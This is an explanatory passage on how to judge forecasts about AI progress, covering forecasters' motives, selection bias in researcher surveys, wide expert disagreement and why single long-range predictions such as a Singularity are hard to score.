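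Some testimony seems to go against AI companies' interest in sales. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies warned that automated research could advance faster than people's ability to control it, and asked the US government to help develop ways of slowing it. However, the investor Marc Andreessen has accused executives who warn about AI of wanting regulation that keeps out competitors. Warning that a product may soon be enormously powerful can also attract investors.

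Sceptics have interests too. A critic who has predicted failure for years has a reputation and an audience to lose, and a researcher whose own approach has lost funding to neural networks has reason to hope those networks stop improving. Motives like these justify checking a forecaster's evidence and past record, but they don't show that a forecast is wrong.

Surveys of researchers also have a selection problem. Grace's team offered $50 to each person they contacted in 2023, and 15 percent replied. Researchers with over 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to take part as the average person contacted. Only 7.6 percent of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI will surpass people. That suggests enthusiasts didn't dominate the survey, but it also means most of the answers came from people who had given the question little thought. Members of the Forecasting Research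 Institute's panel spent a median of 44 minutes on each of its early surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), but still disagreed widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in 2025 a quarter of the experts gave at least an 81 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30 percent or less.

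### Scoring forecasts

A forecaster who gives a 60 percent chance to each of 50 unrelated events should see about 30 of them happen. If only 15 do, she was almost certainly overconfident, because bad luck alone would very rarely produce such a gap. Forecasters can build up such a record within a year or two if they make short-term predictions.

A forecast of a Singularity within a century concerns a single event. Suppose one person gives it an 80 percent chance by 2112 and another gives it 20 percent. If it happens, the first person will have given it four times the probability that the second did, which is only modest evidence that she is the better forecaster. If it doesn't happen by then, nobody will know that until 2112.

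Short-term forecasts can substitute for the long-term one only where the two sides expect different things soon. Someone who expects a Singularity in 2090 and someone who expects none could agree on every benchmark score for 2030, and if they were right, this would favour neither view. Forecasting skill may also fade at longer range, as it did for Kurzweil and for the trend forecasts of technology costs. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best people at standard forecasting questions, but that researchers do not yet know how quickly this skill declines on other kinds of questions.

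The forecasts by Clark, Erdil and Lifland's team are easier to check, because their deadlines all fall by the end of 2028. Suppose AI has built its own successor by then, as Clark forecast, but without the explosion in progress to which Erdil gave a 20 percent chance. People would learn more about the feedback loop from that outcome than from another survey.
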